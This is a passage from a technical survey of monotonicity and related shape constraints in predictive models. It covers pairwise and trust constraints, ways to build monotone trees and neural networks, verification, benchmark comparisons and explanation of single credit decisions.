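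Attributions compare a person with a reference rather than measuring the effect of one more unit of an input. Take SHAP attributions for the credit card score, with reference borrowers who have no cards and carry a balance half the time. SHAP averages the effect of the cards before the borrower's balance is known and their effect afterwards. For someone with four cards and no balance, these effects are +2 and −2, so the cards get an attribution of zero, although each one lowered the score. For someone with four cards and a balance, they are +2 and +6, so the attribution is 4. The average attribution is positive even though the model is not monotone.

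Partial monotonicity also describes a model's predictions, not cause and effect. A hospital's model might predict a higher risk of death for patients on more drugs, because sicker patients get more of them. The model can be monotone in the number of drugs for every possible input, and taking a patient off the drugs could still be fatal. The calculation holds the other inputs fixed, but changing one thing in a person's life generally changes others. Goldstein and colleagues read the curves from the depression trial as showing how the same patient might have responded to the other treatment. This is reasonable in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets which treatment, but seldom for records that a lender or a hospital happens to hold.

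### When one input should count for more than another

Some requirements compare two inputs. A recent late payment should raise estimated risk at least as much as an old one. Let $a$ be the number of recent late payments and $b$ the number of old ones. Chen and Ye call a model weakly pairwise monotone if

$$f(a,\,b+c,\,z)\le f(a+c,\,b,\,z)\quad\text{whenever } a=b \text{ and } c>0,$$

and strongly pairwise monotone if this holds for all $a$ and $b$. Both definitions also assume monotonicity in each input. The weak version suits late payments, because for a borrower with five recent ones and no old ones, a sixth recent one may reveal less than a first old one. Their example of the strong version is crime, where a further felony should always raise the predicted risk of reoffending at least as much as a further misdemeanour.

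The strong version can rule out additive models. Chen and Ye give an example with these default risks, in per cent:

| | No payments 30–59 days late | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments 60+ days late | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| One | 30 | 35 | |
| Two | 40 | | |

An additive model that matches the row and column for borrowers with only one kind of late payment must predict 20 + 30 = 50 per cent for a borrower with one of each. That is more than the 40 per cent for two seriously late payments, so the borrower could improve the score by leaving the milder debt unpaid for another month. If the data contain no one with one of each, the model fits them perfectly and no accuracy test would reveal the problem. To rule this out in general, an additive model's curve for the more serious input must be at least as steep at its flattest point as the other curve is at its steepest. If the serious input's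 effect levels off completely, the other input can have no effect.

Data are a poor guide to pairwise order. Chen and Zhang repeated their simulation with two inputs, weighted 1.2 and 1, and the averages broke the pairwise order in 69.2 per cent of the data sets. In records of about 7,200 defendants in Broward County, Florida, people with two juvenile misdemeanours had reoffended more often than people with two juvenile felonies, but few defendants had that many charges. An unconstrained additive neural network therefore gave misdemeanours more weight than felonies.

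Pairwise comparisons also depend on units, because a one-unit increase must be comparable for both inputs. This works for two counts of late payments, but not for age in years and income in pounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest either fixing an exchange rate between the two inputs or using a looser requirement they call range dominance, where moving the important input across its whole range must change the output at least as much as moving the other across its own.

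### Diminishing returns and trust

A model has diminishing returns in an input if its output is both increasing and concave in that input, so that each equal step adds no more than the one before:

$$f(u+c,z)-f(u,z)\;\ge\; f(v+c,z)-f(v,z)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for } u\le v,\ c>0 .$$

Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, give the example of a tenant who strongly prefers 60 square metres to 50 but cares less about the difference between 90 and 100. Their definition also covers outputs that are decreasing and convex, such as waiting times in the earlier queue example.

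Diminishing returns, like monotonicity, is defined with the other inputs held fixed. Their example is a party whose success depends on the number of guests and the number of bottles of wine. If success were $(\text{guests}\times\text{bottles})^{0.7}$, doubling the guests alone would multiply it by 1.6, and doubling both would multiply it by 2.6, so each input would have diminishing returns even though the two together have increasing returns.

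Any rising transformation of a monotone score is also monotone, so a developer who establishes monotonicity for the score has established it for the probability as well. Diminishing returns in the score, however, may not carry over to the probability. If a logistic score starts at −4 and rises by 0.5 with each late payment, the probabilities for zero, one and two late payments are 1.8, 2.9 and 4.7 per cent, so equal steps in the score produce growing steps in the probability.

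Trust constraints apply when one input shows how far to rely on another. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Shape Constraints for Set Functions*, proposed two versions. Let $a$ be a restaurant's star rating and $b$ the number of reviews behind it. The Edgeworth constraint, named after the economist Francis Edgeworth, requires the rating to matter more when there are more reviews:

$$f(a',b',z)-f(a,b',z)\;\ge\; f(a',b,z)-f(a,b,z)\quad\text{for } a\le a',\ b\le b' .$$

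The trapezoid constraint requires the output to rise with the rating and its range to widen at both ends as reviews accumulate:

$$f(a_{\min},b',z)\le f(a_{\min},b,z),\qquad f(a_{\max},b',z)\ge f(a_{\max},b,z).$$

Suppose the predicted share of users who click on a restaurant rises from 10 per cent at one star to 14 per cent at five stars when it has 5 reviews, and from 4 to 30 per cent when it has 200. Both the Edgeworth and trapezoid constraints hold. If the range with 200 reviews were 12 to 30 per cent instead, the Edgeworth constraint would still hold but the trapezoid constraint would fail, because more evidence of a bad rating would raise the prediction. The TensorFlow tutorial on shape constraints, which accompanies a Google software library, also requires predicted clicks to rise with the number of reviews, as a sign of popularity. The trapezoid constraint could then hold only if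 the number of reviews made no difference at one star, and the tutorial uses the Edgeworth constraint.

Neither trust nor monotonicity implies the other. The credit card score isn't monotone in the number of cards, but it satisfies the Edgeworth constraint because an extra card adds more risk for borrowers with a balance.

### Inputs that don't fit the definition

Some inputs can't sensibly be varied alone. If a model uses the number of loans and total debt, raising the number of loans with debt held fixed means splitting the same debt into smaller loans. Even a lender who is sure that more borrowing raises risk may doubt that splitting does. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues propose joint monotonicity for such pairs, which requires the output to rise when both inputs rise together. In their hotel example, profit is $5ab-2a+9b$ for $a$ beds and $b$ guests. An extra bed in an empty hotel loses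 2, but an extra bed with an extra guest always adds to profit. The lender could similarly choose an amount, say £2,000, and require that one more loan with that much more debt never lowers estimated risk.

Partial monotonicity is the wrong requirement for U-shaped effects. Young and old drivers have more accidents than middle-aged ones, so a car insurer who forced predicted risk to rise with age would flatten the falling part of the curve. The insurer can leave age unconstrained or require risk to fall and then rise. Recoding age as distance from 45 makes the effect monotone, but also assumes that 45 is the safest age and that 30 and 60 are equally risky.

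Categories such as region or occupation have no order, so the definition doesn't apply unless a developer supplies an order, which can be partial. The restaurants in the TensorFlow tutorial have four price bands, and in its simulated data the second-cheapest band attracts the most clicks, so ordering the bands by price would be a mistake. The tutorial's only constraint is that the second band never scores below the cheapest.

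A missing value has no place on an input's scale, so partial monotonicity does not constrain how a model treats it. A model can satisfy partial monotonicity for every reported income and still let applicants with low incomes lower their predicted risk by leaving the income field blank. A lender can prevent this by adding a rule, for example that a blank never gets a lower risk than the lowest reported income. However, the rule can also raise the predicted risk of people who left the field blank for innocent reasons.

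The way a feature is coded can also make a constraint work in the wrong direction. Risk should rise with the number of late payments but fall with the months since the last one. If a file records those months as −7 for borrowers who have never been late, a model whose predicted risk can't rise with months will rate them at least as risky as someone who was late yesterday. The model still satisfies the constraint, because it treats the code −7 as a number of months.

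### Measuring violations in a trained model

The simplest check samples pairs of cases that differ only in the constrained input and counts how often the output moves the wrong way. In the credit card example, half of all such pairs would be violations. But if only one pair in 10,000 violates the order, a test of 10,000 random pairs has a 37 per cent chance of finding no violations. The source of the pairs also matters, because pairs built from real borrowers leave out unusual people, while pairs drawn from all possible inputs include people who couldn't exist.

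Individual curves check a whole range of values for each person. Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Trees*, summarise them with an index that amounts to

$$1-\frac{2V}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of people checked and $V$ counts those whose curve moves the wrong way somewhere. It runs from −1 to 1, and the credit card score would get 0. Ordinary decision trees scored 0.83 on heart disease data, 0.45 on the Broward County data, 0.74 on blog traffic and 0.00 on loan defaults, so about half of the loan cases had a violation. Trees that the language model GPT-5 built, after a request for monotonicity in its instructions, scored 0.99 to 1.00.

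The index counts a tiny dip the same as a large one, so a developer should also report the size of the largest fall. Curves also run through regions without data. In the wine example, the predicted ratings of some low-alcohol wines began to rise at high pH, where the data contained no such wines. A violation in a region like that may never affect anyone, but a new applicant could have inputs in that region.

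Only a proof can show that a model is monotone for every input. For a small decision tree, a solver program can search for two cases that break the order, and if it finds none, none exist. The solver that Sharma and Wehrheim used on the bank's tree returned the customer with an income of 30 and contracts of 9 and 10. For additive models made of straight pieces, you only need to check that no piece slopes the wrong way. Large networks are much harder to check and are discussed in the section on safety.

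Sharma and Wehrheim test models whose inner workings are unavailable by training a decision tree to imitate the model. They use a solver to search the tree for violations of monotonicity, then check whether each one also occurs in the original model. If the solver finds none, this shows only that the tree is monotone. In tests on 90 models, the method could outperform random testing, both in finding violations and in efficiency.

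Even a full proof of monotonicity covers only the function given to the solver. If the lender's software replaces missing incomes with the average before the model runs, the proof does not rule out an applicant gaining by leaving the income field blank.

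## Building monotonicity into trees and neural networks

A developer who finds monotonicity violations in a trained model can restrict training so that it produces only monotone models. Other methods penalise violations during training, prove afterwards that there are none, or repair the finished model.

### Splits in boosted trees

Each tree in a boosted model applies a series of tests to a borrower's data, ending at a leaf that holds the number the model adds to the score. The training program chooses each test by trying many candidates, such as "more than two late payments?", and keeping the one that reduces the error most.

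Suppose risk must rise with late payments. The program rejects any candidate split on late payments that gives the higher value to the leaf with fewer late payments. If the best split gives 0.2 to borrowers with up to two late payments and 0.6 to the rest, the program accepts it.

This check alone isn't enough, because later splits on other inputs can break the order. Suppose the program next divides both leaves by debt:

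| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two late payments | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| More than two | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The rows still average 0.2 and 0.6 if three quarters of the first group and half of the second have low debt. But a third late payment now lowers a high-debt borrower's score from 0.65 to 0.50, although neither new split involved late payments.

The usual remedy is to use the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.6, which is 0.4, as a limit. All leaves under the 0.2 node must be at most 0.4, and all leaves under the 0.6 node must be at least 0.4. In the example, the 0.65 becomes 0.4 and the other three values do not change. If the program later splits the right-hand side at five late payments, with values of 0.5 and 0.9, it adds a new limit at 0.7. Leaves for three to five late payments must then lie between 0.4 and 0.7.

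These limits make the tree monotone for every possible input. Two borrowers who differ only in late payments follow the same path until a split on late payments separates them. The borrower with fewer late payments then can't get a prediction above the midpoint of that split, and the other can't get one below it.

A sum of monotone trees is also monotone. If each tree satisfies $f_t(u,z)\le f_t(v,z)$ whenever $u\le v$, then adding up the inequalities gives

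$$\sum_t \eta f_t(u,z)\ \le\ \sum_t \eta f_t(v,z),$$

where $\eta$ is the positive factor by which the program scales each tree. The requirement is stricter than it has to be, because a sum can rise even when some of its terms fall, and the program rejects every tree that falls anywhere.

### How the boosting libraries differ

The three main boosting libraries all accept a list of monotonic directions, one per input. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) calls monotone boosting the de facto standard in credit modelling.

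The midpoint rule is simple but often too strict. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, give an example in which a split on the constrained input produces leaves of 0.3 and 0.6. A split on another input then divides the 0.6 leaf into leaves of 0.5 and 0.8. Some cases on the left have a true value of 0.7, but the midpoint rule caps their predictions at 0.45, even though the only right-hand leaf they need to stay below is the 0.8 leaf.

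Auguste and his co-authors proposed two looser rules. The faster rule keeps one upper and one lower limit for each leaf, but takes them from the actual values on the other side of the split and updates them as the tree grows. In the example it allows 0.5. The slower rule keeps separate limits for different regions of a leaf, so it allows the correct 0.7. They tested their methods on census records of 48,842 people, requiring predicted income to rise with age, education and working hours. The best method reduced the loss by up to 1 per cent early in training and by about 0.1 per cent at the best point. This gain was small, but the trees were only five levels deep, and they expected more from larger trees.

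They also found that a split on a constrained input near the top of a tree can do harm, because it limits most of the leaves below. The program ignores this effect because it chooses each split for its immediate gain. They therefore multiply the gain of splits on constrained inputs by a factor that depends on depth. With a setting of 2, the factor is 0 at the first two levels, 0.5 at the third and 0.75 at the fourth.

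LightGBM now offers all of these options. The midpoint rule, called "basic", is still the default, although it over-constrains the predictions according to the documentation. The two looser rules are called "intermediate" and "advanced". LightGBM can also fit a linear model within each leaf instead of a constant, but it then enforces the constraint only when choosing splits, not when fitting the linear models, so the final model can violate the constraint.

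XGBoost also uses the midpoint rule. Its documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* says that the faster training methods consider only a limited number of thresholds, so the constraints may rule out every candidate split and leave trees unnecessarily shallow. It suggests allowing more thresholds. Version 3.4.0 added constraints for trees that predict several outputs at once, such as the risk of default within one year and within two. If a split breaks the order for one output, both leaves get the same value for that output. With squared error and no other penalties, this value is the combined average of the two leaves, as in a merge by the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

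CatBoost's *Common parameters* lists monotonicity constraints as available only for numerical inputs and only for training on CPUs. According to Koklev, all three libraries restrict the choice of splits, and none of them constrained categorical inputs in his tests.

### Why non-negative weights are not enough for a network

The non-linear function that each unit of a neural network applies to its weighted sum is called the activation. If every weight is zero or more and the activation never falls, the output can't fall when an input rises. For a network with one inner layer,

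$$f(x)=c+\sum_k a_k\,\sigma(w_k x+b_k),\qquad f'(x)=\sum_k a_k\,w_k\,\sigma'(w_kx+b_k),$$

and every factor in the slope is non-negative. With more layers the slope is a product of matrices without negative entries, as *Efficient Temporal Point Processes via Monotone Alternating Splines* (2026) shows. Training normally makes weights both positive and negative, so developers train an unrestricted number and use its absolute value, square or exponential as the weight. For partial monotonicity, the weights that connect unconstrained inputs to the first layer can stay unrestricted.

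The difficulty comes from the activation function. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,t)$, which is convex because its slope rises from 0 to 1. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a non-decreasing convex function of a convex function. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is therefore convex at any depth, so its slope can never decrease.

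This rules out curves that level off, which are among the most common shapes in practice. Suppose the default rates for zero to four late payments are 5, 15, 20, 22 and 23 per cent, so that the first late payment matters most. The least-squares convex fit to data that level off like this is a straight line, here 8.4, 12.7, 17, 21.3 and 25.6 per cent. No network with non-negative weights and ReLU units can fit these data more closely, however many units it has.

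Bounded activations such as the sigmoid, an S-curve that levels off at both ends, avoid the problem because they can bend either way. Early proofs that networks with these activations can approximate any monotone function needed more inner layers than the model had inputs. In 2022 Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are enough if the activation is a step from 0 to 1.

Bounded activations make training harder. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that units with non-negative weights easily start on the flat part of the activation curve, where small changes in the weights have almost no effect and training slows down. The output is also bounded, so the network can't continue a trend beyond the training data.

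### Networks that can level off

Joseph Sill's network of 1997 uses no activation of the usual kind. It divides a set of rising planes into groups, takes the highest plane in each group and then the lowest of these values:

$$f(x)=\min_g\ \max_{j\in g}\ (w_{gj}\cdot x+b_{gj}),\qquad w_{gj}\ge0 .$$

The maximum lets the function steepen and the minimum lets it level off. Four groups of one line each are enough to fit the default rates above, because the lowest of $5+10x$, $10+5x$, $16+2x$ and $19+x$ is 5, 15, 20, 22 and 23 at the five points. But each prediction depends on a single plane, so each training case adjusts only that plane, and some planes may never be used. Christian Igel's smooth min-max network of 2024 replaces both operations with smooth versions, so every plane contributes. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a related min-max design for safety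 proofs.

A calibrated lattice is a look-up table with interpolation. Each input first passes through its own rising curve, which rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The table stores one value for each corner of the resulting cube, and the model averages the corner values according to how close the case is to each corner. With two inputs,

$$f(x,y)=(1-x)(1-y)\theta_{00}+x(1-y)\theta_{10}+(1-x)y\,\theta_{01}+xy\,\theta_{11}.$$

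The slope in $x$ is $(1-y)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00})+y(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when $\theta_{10}\ge\theta_{00}$ and $\theta_{11}\ge\theta_{01}$, so these two inequalities between stored numbers guarantee that the function never decreases in $x$ anywhere on the square. The four groups of borrowers from earlier sections can serve as the corners. Their partial-order fit was 7 per cent (few late payments, low debt), 8 per cent (many, low), 7 per cent (few, high) and 20 per cent (many, high), so a borrower halfway along both inputs would get the average, 10.5 per cent.

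The table doubles in size with every input, so nine inputs need 512 corners and 30 need more than a billion. Deep lattice networks avoid this by stacking layers of many small lattices, each using only a few inputs. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* notes that lattice methods have run in production ranking systems.

Runje and Shankaranarayana returned to non-negative weights in 2023, but mixed several activations in each layer. Some units use ReLU. Others use its mirror image, $-\max(0,-t)=\min(0,t)$, which rises to zero and then stays flat, so it is concave. A remaining group uses a bounded activation built from both. The default rates above need only the mirror image, since

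$$23+\min(0,x-4)+\min(0,x-3)+3\min(0,x-2)+5\min(0,x-1)$$

gives 5, 15, 20, 22 and 23. The developer has to decide in advance how many units of each kind to use, which Sartor and colleagues consider a weakness because it may need extra tuning.

Lipschitz-bounded networks, which Nolte, Kitouni and Williams introduced in 2023, need no restriction on the signs of the weights. They limit the size of the weights so that the network's slope in each input always lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Adding $\lambda x_i$ for each constrained input then gives

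$$f(x)=g(x)+\lambda\sum_{i\ \text{constrained}}x_i ,$$

whose slope in those inputs lies between 0 and $2\lambda$. The limit also stops small changes in an input from causing large changes in the output. But if $\lambda$ is 3, the function can rise by at most 6 per late payment, which is too little for the lender's isotonic curve, where the rate rises from 13 to 20 per cent between the third and fourth late payments. These networks also depend on special activations, because ordinary ones lose too much flexibility under the weight limit.

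### Alternating the flat side

Sartor and colleagues showed that monotone networks don't need bounded activations. They proved that a network with non-negative weights and three inner layers can pass through any finite set of points that respects the order, provided the side on which the activations saturate alternates from layer to layer. An activation saturates on the side where it levels off, as ReLU does on the left and its mirror image on the right.

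Their construction builds a staircase function. Feeding the mirror image into a ReLU gives a ramp that is flat at 0, rises to 1 and stays flat, and large weights make the ramp as steep as a step. The first layer uses these steps to divide the input space along rising planes. The next two layers combine the pieces into one region for each data point, containing exactly the data points whose value is at least as high. The output layer adds up the jumps from one level to the next.

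Another result of theirs sounds odd at first. A network with ReLU units and weights that are all zero or *negative* can approximate any monotone function if it has at least four layers, although the same network with non-negative weights can't. Two negative layers in a row reverse the direction twice, so the output still rises. For $a$ and $w$ of zero or more,

$$-a\max(0,\,b-wx)=a\min(0,\,wx-b).$$

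The two layers with negative weights therefore act like two layers with positive weights and the mirror-image activation between them. Across the network, the flat side alternates even though the activation stays the same.

Such networks can still be hard to train. If all the constants $b$ start at zero, then whatever the sign of the input, one of the early layers returns only zeros and training has nothing to adjust. To avoid this, Sartor and colleagues let the weights take any sign and split the weight matrix $W$ into its positive part $W^+$ and negative part $W^-$. Each layer computes

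$$W^{+}\sigma(x)+W^{-}\sigma(-x)+b .$$

Both terms rise with $x$, because $\sigma(x)$ rises and has positive weights, while $\sigma(-x)$ falls and has negative weights. The sign of each weight determines which activation it uses, and training sets the signs.

Krasnov and colleagues apply the same idea of unrestricted numbers to a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which has an adjustable one-dimensional curve on every connection instead of a single weight. A list of coefficients defines each curve, and each coefficient equals the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive. Every curve therefore rises, whatever numbers training produces, and a reader can plot each one.

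### Benchmark results

Papers on monotone networks generally use the same few data sets. COMPAS contains the Broward County records on reoffending, with 4 constrained inputs out of 13. The others cover loan defaults (5 of 28), comments on blog posts (8 of 280), the fuel consumption of cars (3 of 7) and heart disease (2 of 13). The first eight rows and the last row of this table come from Sartor and colleagues, and the other two from Krasnov and colleagues:

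| Method | COMPAS, % correct | Loans, % correct | Blogs, error | Cars, squared error | Heart, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5 | 63.7 | 0.176 | – | – |
| Trained, then proved | 68.8 | 65.2 | 0.159 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 0.154 | 10.31 | 89 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 65.1 | 0.161 | 13.34 | 86 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 64.9 | 0.163 | 10.14 | 75 |
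| Mixed activations | 69.2 | 65.3 | 0.154 | 8.37 | 89 |
| Scalable monotone network | 69.3 | 65.0 | 0.150 | 7.44 | 88 |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 69.3 | 65.4 | 0.160 | 7.58 | 90 |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5 | 65.4 | 0.192 | 7.51 | 88.5 |
| Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold | 69.6 | 65.5 | 0.154 | 6.7 | 89.6 |
| Activation by weight sign | 69.5 | 65.4 | 0.149 | 7.34 | 94 |

The older min-max and lattice networks generally did worst among the networks, and the newer designs are hard to rank. This version of COMPAS has 6,172 people. If a fifth of them form the test set, an accuracy near 69 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points from chance alone, which is more than the gap between the best network and the mixed activations. The cars data set has only 392 rows, and the result of 6.7 there had a spread of 4.2 either way. Some networks also did better in smaller versions than the ones in the table.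 For example, a smaller smooth min-max network reached 0.154 on the blog data instead of 0.192.

The plain network with non-negative weights and sigmoids comes surprisingly close to the best result on four of the five data sets. In *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025), however, a basic network with positive weights did poorly on most of the six data sets, some of which are the same. Differences in activation or tuning may explain the disagreement, and either would suggest that careful training matters about as much as the network's design.

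The XGBoost figures are a weak basis for judging boosted trees. In the study by Yakushev and colleagues, a constrained LightGBM model had an error of 0.15 on the blog data, matching the best networks here. However, the two studies may have prepared the data differently.

Krasnov and colleagues also tested their network on synthetic functions that increase in every input. With six inputs, its squared error was 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the smooth min-max network and 16,063 for a Kolmogorov–Arnold network without the monotonicity constraint. The true values lie between 0 and 1, so a constant guess in that range would have an error below 1. Ordinary overfitting can't explain an error of 16,063. The unconstrained network evidently failed altogether, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much monotonicity helps a model that works.

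### Penalties during training

A soft constraint leaves the model unrestricted and adds a penalty to the training loss wherever the slope has the wrong sign. A typical version is

$$\text{loss}+\mu\sum_i \max\!\left(0,\,-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x_i)\right)^{2},$$

where the points $x_i$ are training cases or random inputs and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. It is easy to add to any network and leaves its flexibility almost intact.

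The fit balances the penalty against the error on the data, so the penalty may reduce a violation without removing it. In the lender's original example, the default rate dips from 14 per cent with two late payments to 12 per cent with three. If two fitted values $a$ and $b$ minimise $(14-a)^2+(12-b)^2+\mu\max(0,a-b)^2$, the remaining dip is $2/(1+2\mu)$ points. This is 0.67 points for $\mu=1$ and 0.10 for $\mu=10$, and it stays above zero for any finite $\mu$. Isotonic regression removes the dip by setting both values to 13.

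A penalty also acts only at the points where the program evaluates it. Sartor and colleagues point out that a penalty on training cases enforces the order only for inputs that resemble those cases. For a borrower unlike any in the data, the model may still violate the order.

### Training first and proving afterwards

To build the certified networks listed in the table, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) train a ReLU network with a penalty, then use a solver to check whether its slope in a constrained input is negative anywhere. If it is, they strengthen the penalty and train again. Once the solver finds no violation, the network is proven monotone throughout the range checked, although its structure does not enforce monotonicity.

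The proof is possible because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Each unit is either on or off, and which units are on determines the slope. The solver represents each unit by a variable that is 0 or 1 and searches for a combination that some input can produce and that has a negative slope. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

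The main obstacle is the number of combinations. A network with 200 inner units has up to $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$. Solvers rule out large groups of combinations at once, but may still take impractically long. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that checking monotonicity is as hard as certifying that small changes to an input can't alter a network's decision. Both problems are co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to confirm, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking monotonicity is harder still for networks with sigmoids, so existing checkers are limited to piecewise-linear networks.

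Counterexample-guided learning, which Sivaraman and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the solver during training. The solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates the required order, the program corrects the network on that pair, and the cycle repeats. Each search may be slow, but it can find violations far from the data.

### Reshaping a finished model

A developer can also leave the training alone and change the predictions afterwards. The lender's unconstrained rates of 5, 9, 14, 12 and 20 can become monotone in several ways:

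| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value so far | 5 | 9 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Lowest value from here on | 5 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Sorting the values | 5 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

Taking the highest value so far can only raise predicted risks. A cautious lender might prefer this, but it makes the predictions too high on average. Isotonic regression keeps the average unchanged if each point has the right weight.

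Reshaping suits additive models because each input has its own curve, which the developer can replace without changing the others. In a model with interactions, each input has a separate curve for every combination of the other inputs. To take the highest value so far, the software has to run the model again for every lower number of late payments. With nine constrained inputs of five values each, one prediction could need almost two million runs ($5^9$).

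Reshaping a curve after training has an advantage over constraining it during training when inputs are correlated. Rich Caruana, one of the developers of explainable boosting machines (additive models built from boosted trees), explains in a GitHub discussion that a model can satisfy a constraint on one input and undo its effect through a nearly identical input that has no constraint. Suppose a lender records late payments from its own files and from a credit bureau, and constrains only its own count. If the fitted score rises by 3 for each late payment in the lender's files and falls by 4 for each one at the bureau, a late payment that appears in both lowers the score by 1. The model is still partially monotone in the lender's own count. Caruana considers this a problem for every learning method that constrains only some of the inputs. Reshaping a curve after training avoids this effect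 because the other curves no longer change, but a bureau curve that already sloped downward will stay that way unless the developer reshapes it too.

### Asking a language model for a monotone tree

In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev and colleagues used a language model to build the decision tree. GPT-5 received the training and validation data, a short description of the inputs, and tools for viewing a tree, cutting off branches and replacing them. It could write and run code for up to 20 rounds. Each tree took at most ten minutes to build and cost at most 30 cents. The finished tree makes predictions without the language model.

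For the monotonicity test, the instructions listed the inputs that should raise or lower the outcome. They also explained the violation index from the previous section and asked GPT-5 to maximise it, which its trees did almost perfectly. The accuracy results were:

| Model | Heart disease, AUC | COMPAS, AUC | Loans, AUC | Blogs, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, no constraint | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
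| GPT-5's tree | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| One constrained LightGBM tree | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 100 constrained LightGBM trees | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

GPT-5's trees were much better than ordinary ones on both counts. The experiment included no GPT-5 trees built without the stated directions, so their effect can't be separated from the rest of GPT-5's work. A single constrained LightGBM tree did slightly better on all three AUC comparisons, takes far less computation and is guaranteed to be monotone. Its larger error on the blog data may be an artefact of LightGBM's default setting, which adds only a tenth of each tree's correction. This hardly matters with 100 trees but matters a great deal with one.

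The index also doesn't prove that a model is monotone. Yakushev and colleagues estimated it from 100 test cases and 100 sampled values of each constrained input. Finding no violations among 100 people is compatible with violations for up to about 3 per cent of people. A solver can easily check a single tree exactly, as Sharma and Wehrheim did with the bank's tree. The language model's advantage is with requirements that no library offers as an option, such as a rule that a blank income field must never lower the predicted risk.

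### Guarantee, flexibility and cost

| Approach | Guarantee | Functions it can fit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained boosted trees | Every input | Monotone staircases | Little extra; the default rule is too strict |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | Every input | Convex only | Poor fit where effects level off |
| Non-negative weights, bounded units | Every input | Any monotone shape within a bounded range | Slow, delicate training |
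| Min-max network | Every input | Any monotone shape | Idle planes, unless smoothed |
| Lattices | Every input | Any monotone shape, if the grid is fine enough | Table doubles with each input |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Every input | Slopes up to a limit | Choosing the limit; special activations |
| Activation by weight sign | Every input | Any monotone shape | About that of an ordinary network |
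| Penalty | None | Almost anything | Tuning the strength |
| Training, then proof | Every input checked, if the proof succeeds | Almost any monotone shape | Solver time and retraining |
| Reshaping | Every input, if applied to all constrained inputs | Whatever the original model becomes | Repeated runs, except for additive models |
| Tree from a language model | None until someone checks it | Small trees, including unusual rules | Minutes and cents per tree, plus a check |

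For a lender with a table of borrowers, constrained boosted trees are the natural starting point, because they need only one extra setting to guarantee monotonicity. Neural networks are easier to justify when some of the inputs are images, text or long sequences. One benchmark predicts disease from chest X-rays and a few ordinary inputs, some of them constrained. Krasnov and colleagues list an accuracy of 67.9 per cent for the smooth min-max network when the part that processes the image was fixed in advance, and 70.1 per cent when it was trained together with the monotone part. A boosted-tree model can use such an image only after another model has turned it into numbers, and the two can't normally be trained together.

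## Explaining single predictions of a monotone model

A lender that uses a monotone model still has to explain individual decisions to the people they affect. Because monotonicity is guaranteed for every possible input, the lender can make some statements about a single decision that would be hard to establish for a model without that guarantee.

Take an invented rule that grades an applicant's income, savings and tenure (years in the current job) from 0 to 4, and approves a loan when

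$$\text{income}+2\times\text{savings}+\text{tenure}\ \ge\ 9 .$$

An applicant with grades of 4, 3 and 2 scores 12 and gets the loan.

### Inputs that settle the decision

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values fix the decision, whatever the other inputs are. In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) also require the set to be minimal, meaning that no input can be dropped. For the approved applicant, income and savings suffice, because together they contribute 10 points even if tenure is 0. Neither is enough alone, and tenure is irrelevant.

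To confirm a sufficient reason for an arbitrary model, we might have to try every combination of the remaining inputs. With 20 free inputs of five values each, there are about 95 trillion combinations. A monotone model needs only two. Let $v_L$ be the applicant with every free input at its lowest value, and $v_U$ the applicant with every free input at its highest. Any other combination $x$ lies between these corners, so

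$$\kappa(v_L)\ \le\ \kappa(x)\ \le\ \kappa(v_U),$$

where $\kappa$ is the model's decision. If the corners get the same decision, so does everything between them.

The algorithm starts with every input fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Here the upper corner always gets approval, because it is at least as good as the applicant, so only the lower corner matters:

| Input to free | Lower corner | Score | Decision | Result |
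|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0, 3, 2 | 8 | Refuse | Stays fixed |
| Savings | 4, 0, 2 | 6 | Refuse | Stays fixed |
| Tenure | 4, 3, 0 | 10 | Approve | Freed |

One pass is enough because an input that can't be freed early can't be freed later either, when more of the other inputs are free and the corners are further apart. The algorithm makes two model calls per input, or 60 for a model with 30 inputs, and requires no knowledge of how the model works inside.

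Without monotonicity, any combination of values for the free features could be an exception. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) notes that explaining a classifier's decisions in this sense is intractable in general, unless P = NP. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption behind computing such explanations, although fast algorithms also exist for linear and naive Bayes classifiers.

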